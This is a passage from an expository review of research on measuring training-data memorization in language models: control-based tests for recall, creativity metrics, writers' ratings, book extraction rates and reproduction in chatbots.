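An unseen passage from the same source would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in a ranking of all the scores, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1 percent. This is a conformal test. It doesn't require a theory of how predictable Wikipedia is, because the controls measure that directly.

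At this false-positive rate, a ten-token continuation had to have a probability above 0.95 to pass, or an average of about 0.995 per token. A fifty-token continuation needed only 0.0000089, or about 0.79 per token. After subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues identified 1.06 percent of the seen passages as memorized with ten tokens and 2.64 percent with fifty. So a short continuation can be evidence of memorization, but only if the model gives it a probability close to 1. Testing longer continuations reveals more memorization, even though the model reproduces fewer of them exactly.

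The test needs comparable controls that the model has not seen. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will count ordinary predictable text as memorized. Controls that contain old text make the threshold too high, so the test misses memorized passages. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, and removing them raised the memorized share from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting.

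Checking for such leaks takes a lot of work even when the training data is public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search through 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of 40 words or more. The search led to the removal of 156 candidate texts, but shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

### Novels and their sequels

Tests for recall in fiction need control texts that are also fiction. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff. They prompted the 70-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens at a time from overlapping passages throughout each book, and calculated the probability of the next 50 tokens. After removing quotations from older sources, such as the lines from "The Raven", they used the highest probability in the later book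 as the threshold for the earlier one.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the earlier book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (essays) | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none |

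A match with a book in the training data doesn't by itself show that the model recalled the passage. Llama 3.1 was trained on Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, but it gave the book's sentences no higher probability than those of a novel outside its training data, apart from a single stretch that crossed the threshold. If a story by Llama 3.1 shared a phrase with *Killer Instinct*, coincidence or a common source would be a better explanation than recall.

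The thresholds are very low because so many words could come next in a novel. Even the most predictable stretch of *The Secret of Secrets* had an average probability of at most 0.38 per token. That is well below the 0.79 for Wikipedia, which suggests that a match of a given length is stronger evidence of recall in a novel than in an encyclopedia. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and the Wikipedia controls still included the passages with old text.

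A passage can be above the threshold even if the model would practically never write it. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, the model would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of producing the passage once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, the model would have a 95 percent chance of reproducing only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

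The same number gives a rough idea of how often a fifty-token match with a novel could arise by accident. Imagine a model that had stored nothing, and a corpus of six trillion tokens in which no stretch is more predictable than 10⁻²¹. A short story has perhaps 200 positions where a fifty-token match could begin. The expected number of accidental matches is then at most

200 × (6 × 10¹²) × 10⁻²¹ = 0.0000012,

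or about one in every million stories. Real corpora contain a lot of text that is easier to predict than a thriller, so the figure doesn't apply to licences or liturgy. But for fifty tokens of distinctive prose, coincidence is not a serious explanation, and the remaining question is whether the words came from the training data or from the prompt.

### Copies with small changes

An exact search can miss a recalled passage if the model altered it slightly. If a model reproduced sixty words of a novel but changed every tenth word, no matching run would be longer than nine words, and matches that short often occur by chance.

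Cooper and colleagues deal with this by fixing a tolerance ε. A passage s counts as present in the training data if the data contain some sequence y of the same length with

d(y, s) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of difference such as the Levenshtein distance. With ε = 0, only exact copies count. When they allowed up to five edits in fifty tokens, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would produce within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3 to 18.7 percent.

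A tolerance also makes accidental matches more likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing five tokens in a fifty-token passage can produce about 7 × 10²⁸ different strings. Nearly all are nonsense, but a model might write some of them without having seen the original. The same tolerance therefore has to apply to the unseen text. For *The Hunger Games*, this raised the threshold from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶, a small increase for a test that also catches altered copies. Paraphrases are much harder to handle, because two passages can have similar content simply by describing similar events.

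The definition also affects how to interpret the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, which seems to show that a model can reproduce text it never saw. Cooper and colleagues object that a passage still counts as seen if near-duplicates of it remain in the data, so completing it is evidence of memorization.

### Openings, proverbs and quotations

Cooper and colleagues did not test story openings or proverbs separately, but their reasoning applies to them too. "Once upon a time there was a poor woodcutter" will match many folk tales. The model may well have stored the first few words as a formula, and "a poor woodcutter" is a fairly predictable continuation, so the match is not evidence that the model was recalling a particular tale.

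Proverbs and idioms can provide evidence of recall in far fewer than fifty tokens. In the idiom test by Haviv and colleagues, the single word "milk" was enough. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the words are if the model stored them than if it did not. A longer match usually increases that difference, but an unusual enough word can too.

The second half of Dickens's opening line is weaker evidence of recall than the first. After "It was the best of times, it was the", a model could guess "worst of times" from the pattern alone. An invented sentence can serve as a control. If the model continues "It was the driest of summers, it was the" with "wettest of summers", it is completing a contrast it has never seen. The words "best of times" are much harder to guess after a bare "It was the". If the story goes on to the age of wisdom, the age of foolishness and the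 epoch of belief, recall becomes the only plausible explanation, because the pattern does not determine those nouns.

How much of a quotation the request gave away also matters. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a test in which a computer searches for a prompt that is shorter than a given quotation but makes the model produce it. Finding one counts as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of this test on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They found a 14-token prompt that gave the quotation's 17 tokens an average probability above 0.9. But they also found a 22-token prompt that did the same for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words from the remark. Similarly, if a user describes a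 famous line closely enough, a model may produce it mostly by following the description.

For other prose, an exact match of about fifty tokens, or somewhat under forty words, is enough to conclude that the model copied the passage from somewhere, provided the wording is distinctive. Five or six matching words aren't enough unless the wording is very unusual. Matches between these lengths need a control, which is harder to choose for a finished story than it was for Wikipedia. A model tends to give a high probability to whatever it has just written, including new sentences, so almost everything in the story would look memorized when compared with human prose. A fairer comparison would be with passages of similar length from the model's other stories that match nothing in the corpus. That requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot often don't have.

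Unseen texts for comparison are harder to find for the classics that models are most likely to have stored. As Cooper and colleagues point out, Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so no unseen one exists. Recent mysteries by other writers can be used instead, but they may be harder or easier to predict than Doyle's, so anyone claiming that a model recalled a Holmes passage has to state which texts they used as the baseline.

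## Does the absence of a match show that a passage is creative?

Psychologists commonly define creativity as a combination of *novelty* and *appropriateness*, so a creative expression has to be original and also make sense in its context. The Creativity Index covers only novelty, in the narrow sense of wording that does not occur in a corpus. A search would presumably find no match for either "her father's accordion had drifted as far as the lighthouse" or "her lighthouse had accordioned as far as the drift", but only the first makes sense.

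In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues measured how often new wording is also creative. They had 26 professional writers judge passages of fiction phrase by phrase.

### Ratings by professional writers

The human fiction consisted of 50 passages of about 400 words each from stories in *The New Yorker*. Saakyan and colleagues gave OLMo 7B or OLMo-2 32B a one-sentence summary of each passage and asked for a fragment of similar length in the author's style. Both models have public training data, so the researchers could search it directly for matches instead of using a substitute corpus. The human passages were supposed to be absent from that data, but two were later found in it and excluded from the analysis.

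The passages were split at punctuation into phrases, and about half of the phrases, those with enough new n-grams, were highlighted. Three writers read each passage and answered three questions about every highlighted phrase:

- Does it make sense on its own? "From it cloud on East Tenth Street" does not.
- Does it fit the context? "And so Alice flourished" does not fit after a sentence about how sad and dull her life has become.
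- Is it novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original?

A phrase counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three questions. The writers could also mark creative phrases that nobody had highlighted. They produced 8,618 ratings, including those from a small follow-up with newer models. They judged the phrase novel in only about 7 percent of the ratings, and judged that it did not fit in about 8 percent.

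The writers often disagreed about which phrases were novel. Their agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, which for this type of score means that two writers gave the same answer about 89 percent of the time. But if each writer had marked 7 percent of the phrases at random, two writers would still have agreed about 87 percent of the time, because both would have left most phrases unmarked. So the ratings are better evidence of how often writers find a phrase novel than of which phrases are novel.

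### A graded measure of new wording

Saakyan and colleagues measured the novelty of each phrase by its *perplexity*, which is high when the words are hard to predict. They took the predictions from counts in the training data. For a word w, let c be the longest run of words directly before it that occurs anywhere in the data. Then

P(w) = (number of times w follows c in the data) / (number of times c occurs in the data)

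An ordinary n-gram model uses a fixed number of preceding words. This one is unbounded, because c can be any length, and it backs off to a shorter run when the longer one does not occur in the data. Suppose the data contain "at the bottom of the" 1,000 times, followed by "stairs" 200 times and by "heart" once. If that is the longest run that matches, "stairs" has a probability of 0.2 and "heart" 0.001.

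The perplexity of a phrase of N words is

(P(w_1) × … × P(w_N))^(−1/N)

For three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. On average, each word is as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. The formula gives a probability of 0 to a word that never follows c, which would make the perplexity infinite, so the calculation presumably replaces zeros with a small number. L-uniqueness depends only on whether a run of words occurs in the corpus, whereas perplexity also depends on how often the words occur together.

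### Most new phrases are not creative

The writers were more likely to find a phrase creative if it had higher perplexity, but even very unusual wording usually didn't qualify. In the statistical model that Saakyan and colleagues fitted, each standard deviation of log perplexity multiplied the odds by 1.96. They estimated that a typical writer would find a human-written phrase of average perplexity creative about 3.6 percent of the time, rising to 6.8 percent at one standard deviation above average and 12.5 percent at two.

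The ratings show the same pattern. In about 91 percent of the ratings in the highest-perplexity quarter, the writer did not call the phrase creative. That quarter also included many phrases that no writer called creative, 79 percent of the distinct phrases in it. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the analysis also included phrases outside the highlighted set and counted a writer's failure to mark one as a "no".

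Creative phrases can also use common wording. About 25 percent of the phrases that writers found creative had below-average perplexity, and 8 percent were in the lowest quarter. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a *New Yorker* story. The writer who chose it admired how it conveys the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. This effect depends on the surrounding story, which a search for matching words does not take into account.

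### New wording that does not fit

Phrases with higher perplexity fit their context less often in the models' passages, but perplexity made no difference in the *New Yorker* passages. Each standard deviation increase in perplexity lowered the odds of a good fit by about 38 percent for OLMo-2 and 16 percent for the older OLMo, although the older model's difference from human writers was not statistically clear.

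The effect is small in absolute terms, since most phrases fit. Under the fitted model, a typical writer would accept 98.7 percent of OLMo-2's phrases at average perplexity and 96.8 percent at two standard deviations above it. One possible reason for the decline is that sampling occasionally draws an unlikely word, which raises the perplexity and may also spoil the sentence. A novelist also writes unlikely words, but can delete the ones that don't work before publishing the story.

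The follow-up study tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. In one passage by GPT-5, someone says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase had very high perplexity, and it appears among the paper's examples of phrases that don't fit. The instructions to the writers praised a similar image about tables, so giving feelings to furniture was not in itself the problem.

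The odds that a phrase would seem creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude as for the human authors, much the same as for the two OLMo models. But each of the newer models contributed only five passages, so the estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5, the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 94 percent of those for the human authors. New wording again tended to fit badly, but the effect was not statistically significant. The novelty scores for these models are approximate because neither company releases its training data. The human fiction also set a high standard, since it came from one of the most selective magazines in the world.

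### Borrowed sentence structure

A sentence can have new wording and still follow a very common pattern. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) studied such patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a lonely keeper in a ruined lighthouse" both become article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. A *syntactic template* is a part-of-speech sequence that recurs often in a collection of texts. Shaib and colleagues used the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length, from four to eight words.

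They used three measures of repetition:

- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per token is the number of templates relative to the length of the texts.
- The compression ratio is the size of the part-of-speech sequence divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a higher ratio means less variety.

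Of the film review summaries written by OLMo, 97 percent contained a six-word template, as did 98 percent of GPT-4o's and 46 percent of those written by humans. About 75 percent of OLMo's templates were among the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of its training data, compared with 34 percent of other sequences. But a common sentence pattern is no better evidence of recall than a common phrase like "closed the door behind her".

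Parts of speech are more useful for finding altered copies. Shaib and colleagues prompted OLMo 7B with the openings of passages that occur many times in its training data. The model's continuation matched the original word for word in 5.3 percent of cases, and its parts of speech matched in 6.4 percent. The second figure includes the exact copies, so comparing parts of speech added about one percentage point.

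In one of the additional cases, a film review, the training text says that something "may veer into the quartiers of irritation", and OLMo wrote that it "could veer into the quarters of annoyance". A search for long exact matches would miss this, but OLMo can hardly have written the sentence independently. Both versions read like the output of a program that swaps words for synonyms, so OLMo may have altered this text or recalled another altered copy. Other cases are weaker evidence of recall. For example, a model could produce a property listing with different rents by filling in a standard form. Because of such cases, and because there were no unseen passages for comparison, the extra percentage point does not show how much altered recall an exact search misses.

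### Automatic measures give different answers

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that devised the Creativity Index, compared four automatic measures of creativity in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*: the Creativity Index, perplexity, syntactic templates and scores from a language model acting as a judge. One of their tests used 150 film plots by people, all labeled creative, and 150 by language models, all labeled uncreative. As a check, they showed readers 100 pairs, and in 88 the readers found the human plot more creative. The labels are therefore reasonable on average, but a measure could do well just by recognizing machine-written text.

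Tutone and colleagues instead compared automatic scores with readers' ratings of their 200 short stories by people and models. The two studies gave different pictures of the same measures:

| Measure | Film plots: average for people and for models | Short stories: relation to readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 and 0.53 | almost none |
| Perplexity | 7.03 and 7.36, with heavy overlap | weakly negative for most qualities |
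| Compression ratio | 5.47 and 6.03, so the human plots were more varied | more repetitive stories seemed more elaborate |
| Model judge | 2.69 and 2.02 out of 5 | weak, with a strong preference for model-written stories |

The index separated the human plots from the model plots by 0.19, about three times the typical spread within each group. On the short stories, its scores hardly matched the readers' judgments. These results are compatible if the index is a good measure of whether the wording is typical of language models but a poor measure of whether readers like a story.

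The readers in the second study may also have judged different words from the ones the index scored. Tutone and colleagues offered every story in English and Italian, and 105 of their 115 readers were native Italian speakers. Anyone who chose the Italian translation would not have seen the original English wording.

Perplexity did badly in both studies, although it predicted creativity in the study by Saakyan and colleagues. They measured it on single phrases, using probabilities from counts in the training data, while Tutone and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to calculate it for whole stories. An unpredictable phrase can be the best one in a story, but a story that is unpredictable throughout may just be hard to follow.

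The results for sentence structure conflict, and length may partly explain why. Longer texts tend to compress better because they have more room for repetition, and readers may also find longer stories more elaborate.

### Wording and ideas

Lu, Liu and colleagues also applied the Creativity Index to solutions to practical problems, such as using everyday objects for an unintended purpose. Unconventional solutions scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75. The researchers had rephrased both kinds in a consistent style, which would have removed most differences in wording. So the result mainly confirms that the index does not detect original ideas expressed in ordinary language.

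*GENIE* (2026) tested the reverse case, in which the wording changes but the story doesn't. A language model paraphrased 100 model-written stories and also made versions of each with a single change, such as a different plot or setting. Paraphrasing alone raised the Creativity Index by 1.29 standard deviations, more than changing the plot (0.93) or the setting (0.97). The test compared the stories with other model-written stories instead of web pages, so the effect sizes might differ in a web search. But paraphrasing a recalled chapter would very probably raise its index even though nothing in the story was new.

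The size of the gap also depends on the range of L. Lu, Liu and colleagues divided the sum by the number of values of L, so that scores run from 0 to 1. With L from 5 to 7, human plots scored 0.19 higher than model plots, but with L from 5 to 11 the gap was only 0.09. They took this as evidence that the index is unreliable. However, most of the change comes from the averaging. Multiplying by the number of values gives a total gap of 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 for the shorter range and 7 × 0.09 = 0.63 for the longer one. Nearly all the longer runs are unique in both groups, so they add almost nothing to the total gap but lower the average. A percentage lead therefore means little unless the range of L is known.

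A different n-gram measure can lead to the opposite conclusion. Alignment lowered the Creativity Index, but *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) cites researchers who used a related measure and found that post-training raises novelty above the average human level.

### Language models as judges

A language model can use context, which a search for matching words cannot. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a few examples and asked it to find the novel phrases in passages. It scored 41 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed phrases and false alarms, while random guessing scored about 10. It was much worse at finding phrases that did not fit, scoring 13.5 compared with 2.3 for guessing.

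They then counted the novel phrases that GPT-5 found in pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a model. When a text led by one standard deviation in this count, the odds that an expert preferred it were 88 percent higher. The same lead in the Creativity Index raised the odds by 66 percent, but the advantage of GPT-5's count was too small to be statistically clear. Either measure may have predicted the experts' choices partly because it tended to be higher for the human text in each pair.

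Other judges did worse. Llama 3.3 70B, which Tutone and colleagues used, gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90, but the readers saw no clear difference between the two groups. Among the human stories, the judge's surprise scores barely correlated with the readers' (0.01).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, gave higher average scores to the human film plots. But when the researchers counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, 3 of the 300 plots qualified. All three were human, but the other 147 human plots failed, so the overall accuracy was 51 percent. The judge was also inconsistent. It assessed 20 problem-solving cases three times each and gave the same verdict every time in only 40 percent of them. These are older models, and a newer judge might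 be more reliable, but its scores would still need checking against readers' ratings.

### Separate labels for recall and creativity

A researcher studying what happens inside a model during recall needs examples of both recalled and composed text. The Creativity Index is a poor way to select them because composed text made of ordinary phrases can score low and an altered copy can score high. Readers' ratings are also a poor way, because readers can rate a story highly when it uses a quotation well. If the researcher compared admired passages with dull ones, a difference in the model's activations might reflect the quality of the writing rather than recall.

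Each passage therefore needs two labels, and all four combinations can occur:

| | Recalled | Composed |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the story | A line of Dickens that a character quotes at the right moment | The accordion at the lighthouse, for a reader who likes it |
| Does not work | A copyright notice in the middle of a scene | The lighthouse that "had accordioned as far as the drift" |

The label for recall has to come from evidence about the model and its training data, such as the comparison with unseen text. Readers have to judge creativity, preferably more than three per phrase, because the professional writers agreed so little. A study of recall could omit the creativity label, but including it would help check that a supposed sign of recall is not just a sign of dull writing.

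## How much stored text do models reproduce, and when?

Barmina and colleagues distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can reproduce when someone tries to elicit it (for example, by giving it a text's opening), from its *propensity*, what it tends to reproduce when nobody is trying.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measured the ability of 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, to reproduce text from 200 books. The models were text-continuation models, not chatbots. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used as training data. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

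The test moves through a book in steps of ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Each passage z is 100 tokens long, and the first 50 serve as the prompt. The test calculates p(z), the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens under top-40 sampling. A single pass over the passage gives the probability of every token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. The passage counts as extracted if p(z) is at least 0.1 percent, which means the model would write the exact words at least once in a thousand attempts on average. That requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. In novels published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached this level.

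For a whole book, the study uses *extraction coverage*, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one 50-token continuation with a probability above a chosen threshold. Fifty tokens are roughly 150 to 200 characters, so most characters belong to 15 or 20 different continuations and count as covered if any one of them passes the threshold.

Developers trained all three models in this table on Books3, which includes both novels:

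| Model | Novel | Coverage, p(z) at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
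| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The same novel can be almost entirely extractable from one model and barely extractable from another, even when both were trained on it. Larger models usually memorized more, but among Llama models of similar size, newer versions generally memorized more than older ones.

An average over many books doesn't show this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of a random sample of passages from Books3, but effectively all of *1984*. At the 0.1 percent threshold, coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books in both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, though it was above 10 percent for many others. The heavily memorized books were often popular, which the researchers had expected because text from popular books also appears in other sources.

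Coverage also depends on how much of the book the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. So a passage that fails the standard test may still be stored, and the model may reproduce it when given a longer excerpt. Longer prompts did not raise coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel that the model could not have seen, which stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice.

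Models may have memorized some passages of a novel from sources other than the novel itself. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that appear on many web pages.

The test supplies the correct 50 tokens before every passage, so high coverage doesn't mean a model will recite a whole book. Even when Llama 3.1 70B produced its near-complete copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it tended to stop at the ends of chapters, and the researchers' program had to insert the next chapter heading. The researchers call this copy an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also obtained long, near-verbatim stretches of some novels from deployed commercial models.

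Fine-tuning, which means additional training on a small set of texts, can make a model reproduce text that it didn't reproduce before. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), the original models reproduced almost nothing word for word from a set of public-domain works. After fine-tuning, more than 90 percent of the outputs for one Dutch set were exact copies from the works. A novelist who fine-tunes a model on their earlier books to get more prose in the same style might therefore get sentences copied from those books.

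### When the prompt contains no training text

Barmina and colleagues compared capability with propensity in the same models. Their method needs a model's complete training data, which few developers release. They used three open base models:

- Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters that trained on openly licensed English text
- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish and one-third English text
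- OLMo 3 32B, from a different developer

They tested DFM Decoder against its English and Danish data separately, which makes four pairs of a model and a corpus. For each pair they collected outputs of up to 256 tokens in five settings:

- no prompt, only the marker that opens a new document
- a single common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by a volunteer
- a sentence close to the training domains, from a source that the model had not seen, such as a newer Wikipedia article
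- the first 50 tokens of a training document

The last setting measures capability and the other four measure propensity. Each setting produced 10,000 outputs per pair, or 200,000 altogether. A program searched each output for the longest spans that also occur in the training data. The next table shows the share of outputs with a matching span of at least 50 tokens, the usual minimum for ruling out coincidence. It leaves out spans that only repeat one phrase.

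| Prompt | Comma, English | DFM Decoder, English | DFM Decoder, Danish | OLMo 3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the training domains | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Prompts made of ordinary sentences rarely led to a long match. In all four pairs, sentences close to the training domains did so more often than everyday ones, but much less often than training openings. With no prompt, three of the four pairs produced at least as many long matches as they did with training openings. The exception was DFM Decoder on English, because the model mostly wrote Danish without a prompt, which left little English to match.

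The rates in the last row are also much higher than a conventional extraction test would give, because most of the long matches came from documents other than the prompted one. The models continued the prompted document correctly for 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of cases.

To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score from p, the rate in one of the first four settings, and c, the rate with training openings:

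propensity score = p / (p + c)

For OLMo 3 without a prompt, this gives 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.821. With everyday sentences, it gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08. A score of 0.5 means the model reproduces as much when nobody is trying to extract text as when someone is, and a higher score means it reproduces more when nobody is trying.

The score is relative, so a model with rates of 0.8 and 9.0 percent gets the same score as one with rates of 0.08 and 0.9 percent, although the first model reproduces ten times as much. The score is also unstable when both rates are low. With p = 0.2 percent and c = 0.4 percent, adding a tenth of a percentage point to p raises the score from 0.33 to 0.43. With p = 2 percent and c = 4 percent, the same addition raises it from 0.33 to only 0.34. Barmina and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the two rates.

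The 41.4 percent figure is a poor guide to fiction because 82 percent of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like computer code. Among the remaining outputs, 8.7 percent had a long match. Excluding code also lowered the rate with training openings, from 9.0 to 6.3 percent, so the score was still above 0.5, at 0.58. For everyday sentences, the rate was 0.7 percent.

Barmina and colleagues generated ten outputs from each prompt. The share of prompts with a long match in at least one output was 3.3 to 7.2 percent for everyday sentences, 10.7 to 16.2 percent for sentences close to the training domains, and 21.1 to 35.9 percent for training openings.

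If every training opening were equally likely to produce a long match, rates of 9.0 to 13.6 percent per output would give 61 to 77 percent of the openings at least one long match in ten outputs. The actual share was less than half of that, so some openings must have produced long matches repeatedly while most produced none. For everyday sentences, the same calculation gives 4 to 9 percent, which is close to the actual share. Long matches after these sentences seem to have been occasional accidents of sampling that could follow many different sentences, so they are hard to predict from the prompt.

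### What the long matches were

Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matching outputs for each pair and setting, mostly those with the longest matches. A language model sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked the result. Without a prompt, about half of Comma's matches were licences and code, and many others were pages that follow a template. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises and other code. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers, such as auction announcements and summonses to people with claims on an estate.

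Models often followed sentences close to the training domains with boilerplate from the same genre, such as an open-access licence notice after a sentence from an academic text. They followed everyday sentences with Bible passages, reading-comprehension texts or repetitive loops. The Bible passages are the closest to literature in these results, and a great many copies of the Bible exist online.

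Widely copied text explains only some of these matches. Barmina and colleagues repeated the count using only spans whose first 50 tokens occur exactly once in the training data. Comma produced such a span in 6.6 percent of its unprompted outputs and in 5.1 percent of its outputs when prompted with openings from the training data. Some of these spans may be code, so the rate for unique prose could be lower, but filtering out well-known boilerplate would still leave many long matches.

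A much larger search found very little reproduced prose. *Mimir* (2026) audits a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained on data its developers considered permissible to use. They prompted it with 64-token openings more than 136 million times, and it exactly reproduced the next 64 tokens in 5,562 cases. Only 61 of these matches contained coherent prose, and one more counted as expressive prose. The only match that raised a moderate copyright concern was a predictable continuation of a traditional repetitive song, which the model could have produced by following the pattern rather than by recall. The model is small, and its data may have contained few modern novels, so a larger model trained on Books3 would probably give a different result.

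### Chatbots asked for stories

The results from Barmina and colleagues don't apply directly when someone asks a chatbot for a story. They tested only base models, and they warn that post-training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce stored text. They also used controlled prompts rather than real requests. They did not test prompts that name a text's title, author or topic without quoting it, as people often do when they want a story like one they know.

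In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots with ordinary requests. The models included 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The requests included 1,000 story ideas that people had posted on Reddit after the models' training data ended. Since most of the training data was secret, the researchers looked for exact matches of at least 50 characters between the models' output and a ten-terabyte snapshot of the web.

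Half of the stories had no match of that length. Requests to explain or inform produced between 3 and 10 times as much overlap as creative ones. Encyclopedia articles had the most, with over 27 percent of their text in matching strings. Human answers to the same Reddit prompts overlapped less with the web than the models' answers did on average.

Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, far shorter than 50 tokens. One matching string, from Claude 3 Haiku, was "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across", which many writers could have produced independently. Across all kinds of writing, about 2.5 percent of the responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters. Fifty tokens come to at least 150 characters, so fewer than 2.5 percent of responses can have had a match as long as those Barmina and colleagues counted. The share for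 stories was presumably even lower. But the snapshot ended in March 2022 and contained no private material, so the true rates may be higher.

To test whether memorization contributed to the overlap, Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about real events. The overlap was almost twice as high for events before the training data ended as for later ones. They did not run a similar comparison for fiction, where it would be harder to set up. Telling the models to avoid any existing text reduced the average overlap, but matching strings of 600 to 700 characters still appeared occasionally. That test covered travel posts, fictional letters and satire, but not the Reddit stories.

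*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model Llama 3.1 8B with two post-trained versions of it, both called Tulu 3. The first was post-trained only on example answers, while the second was also trained on people's preferences and with reinforcement learning. The first three columns show how much of the models' stories, poems and speeches consisted of 11-grams that also occur in the Pile, a large public corpus. The last two show how often the models continued a passage from a book, and how often they recited the opening of a named book or poem on request. In both tests, an output counted if it reproduced more than half of the original words in order.

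| Model | Stories | Poems | Speeches | Continued a book passage | Recited on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 12.4% | 22.3% | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Tulu 3, example answers only | 19.8% | 7.1% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| Tulu 3, full post-training | 7.5% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 1.2% | 28.0% |

Full post-training reduced the overlap in stories by more than half, although the stage that trained on example answers slightly increased it. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found more overlap after RLHF. The two studies used different models and corpora, so the effect probably depends on how a developer carries out the post-training. An 11-gram is much too short to show recall by itself, so the drop in stories could mean fewer stock phrases, fewer memorized passages or both.

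The last two columns are more informative about memory. After post-training, the model almost stopped continuing book passages but recited famous openings as often as before. It had evidently kept at least some stored text and become less likely to produce it when given only an excerpt. The two tests used different books, so they don't show that any particular passage survived. Still, a chatbot that fails to continue a novel's opening may well have the novel stored, and it might reproduce the text if asked in another way.

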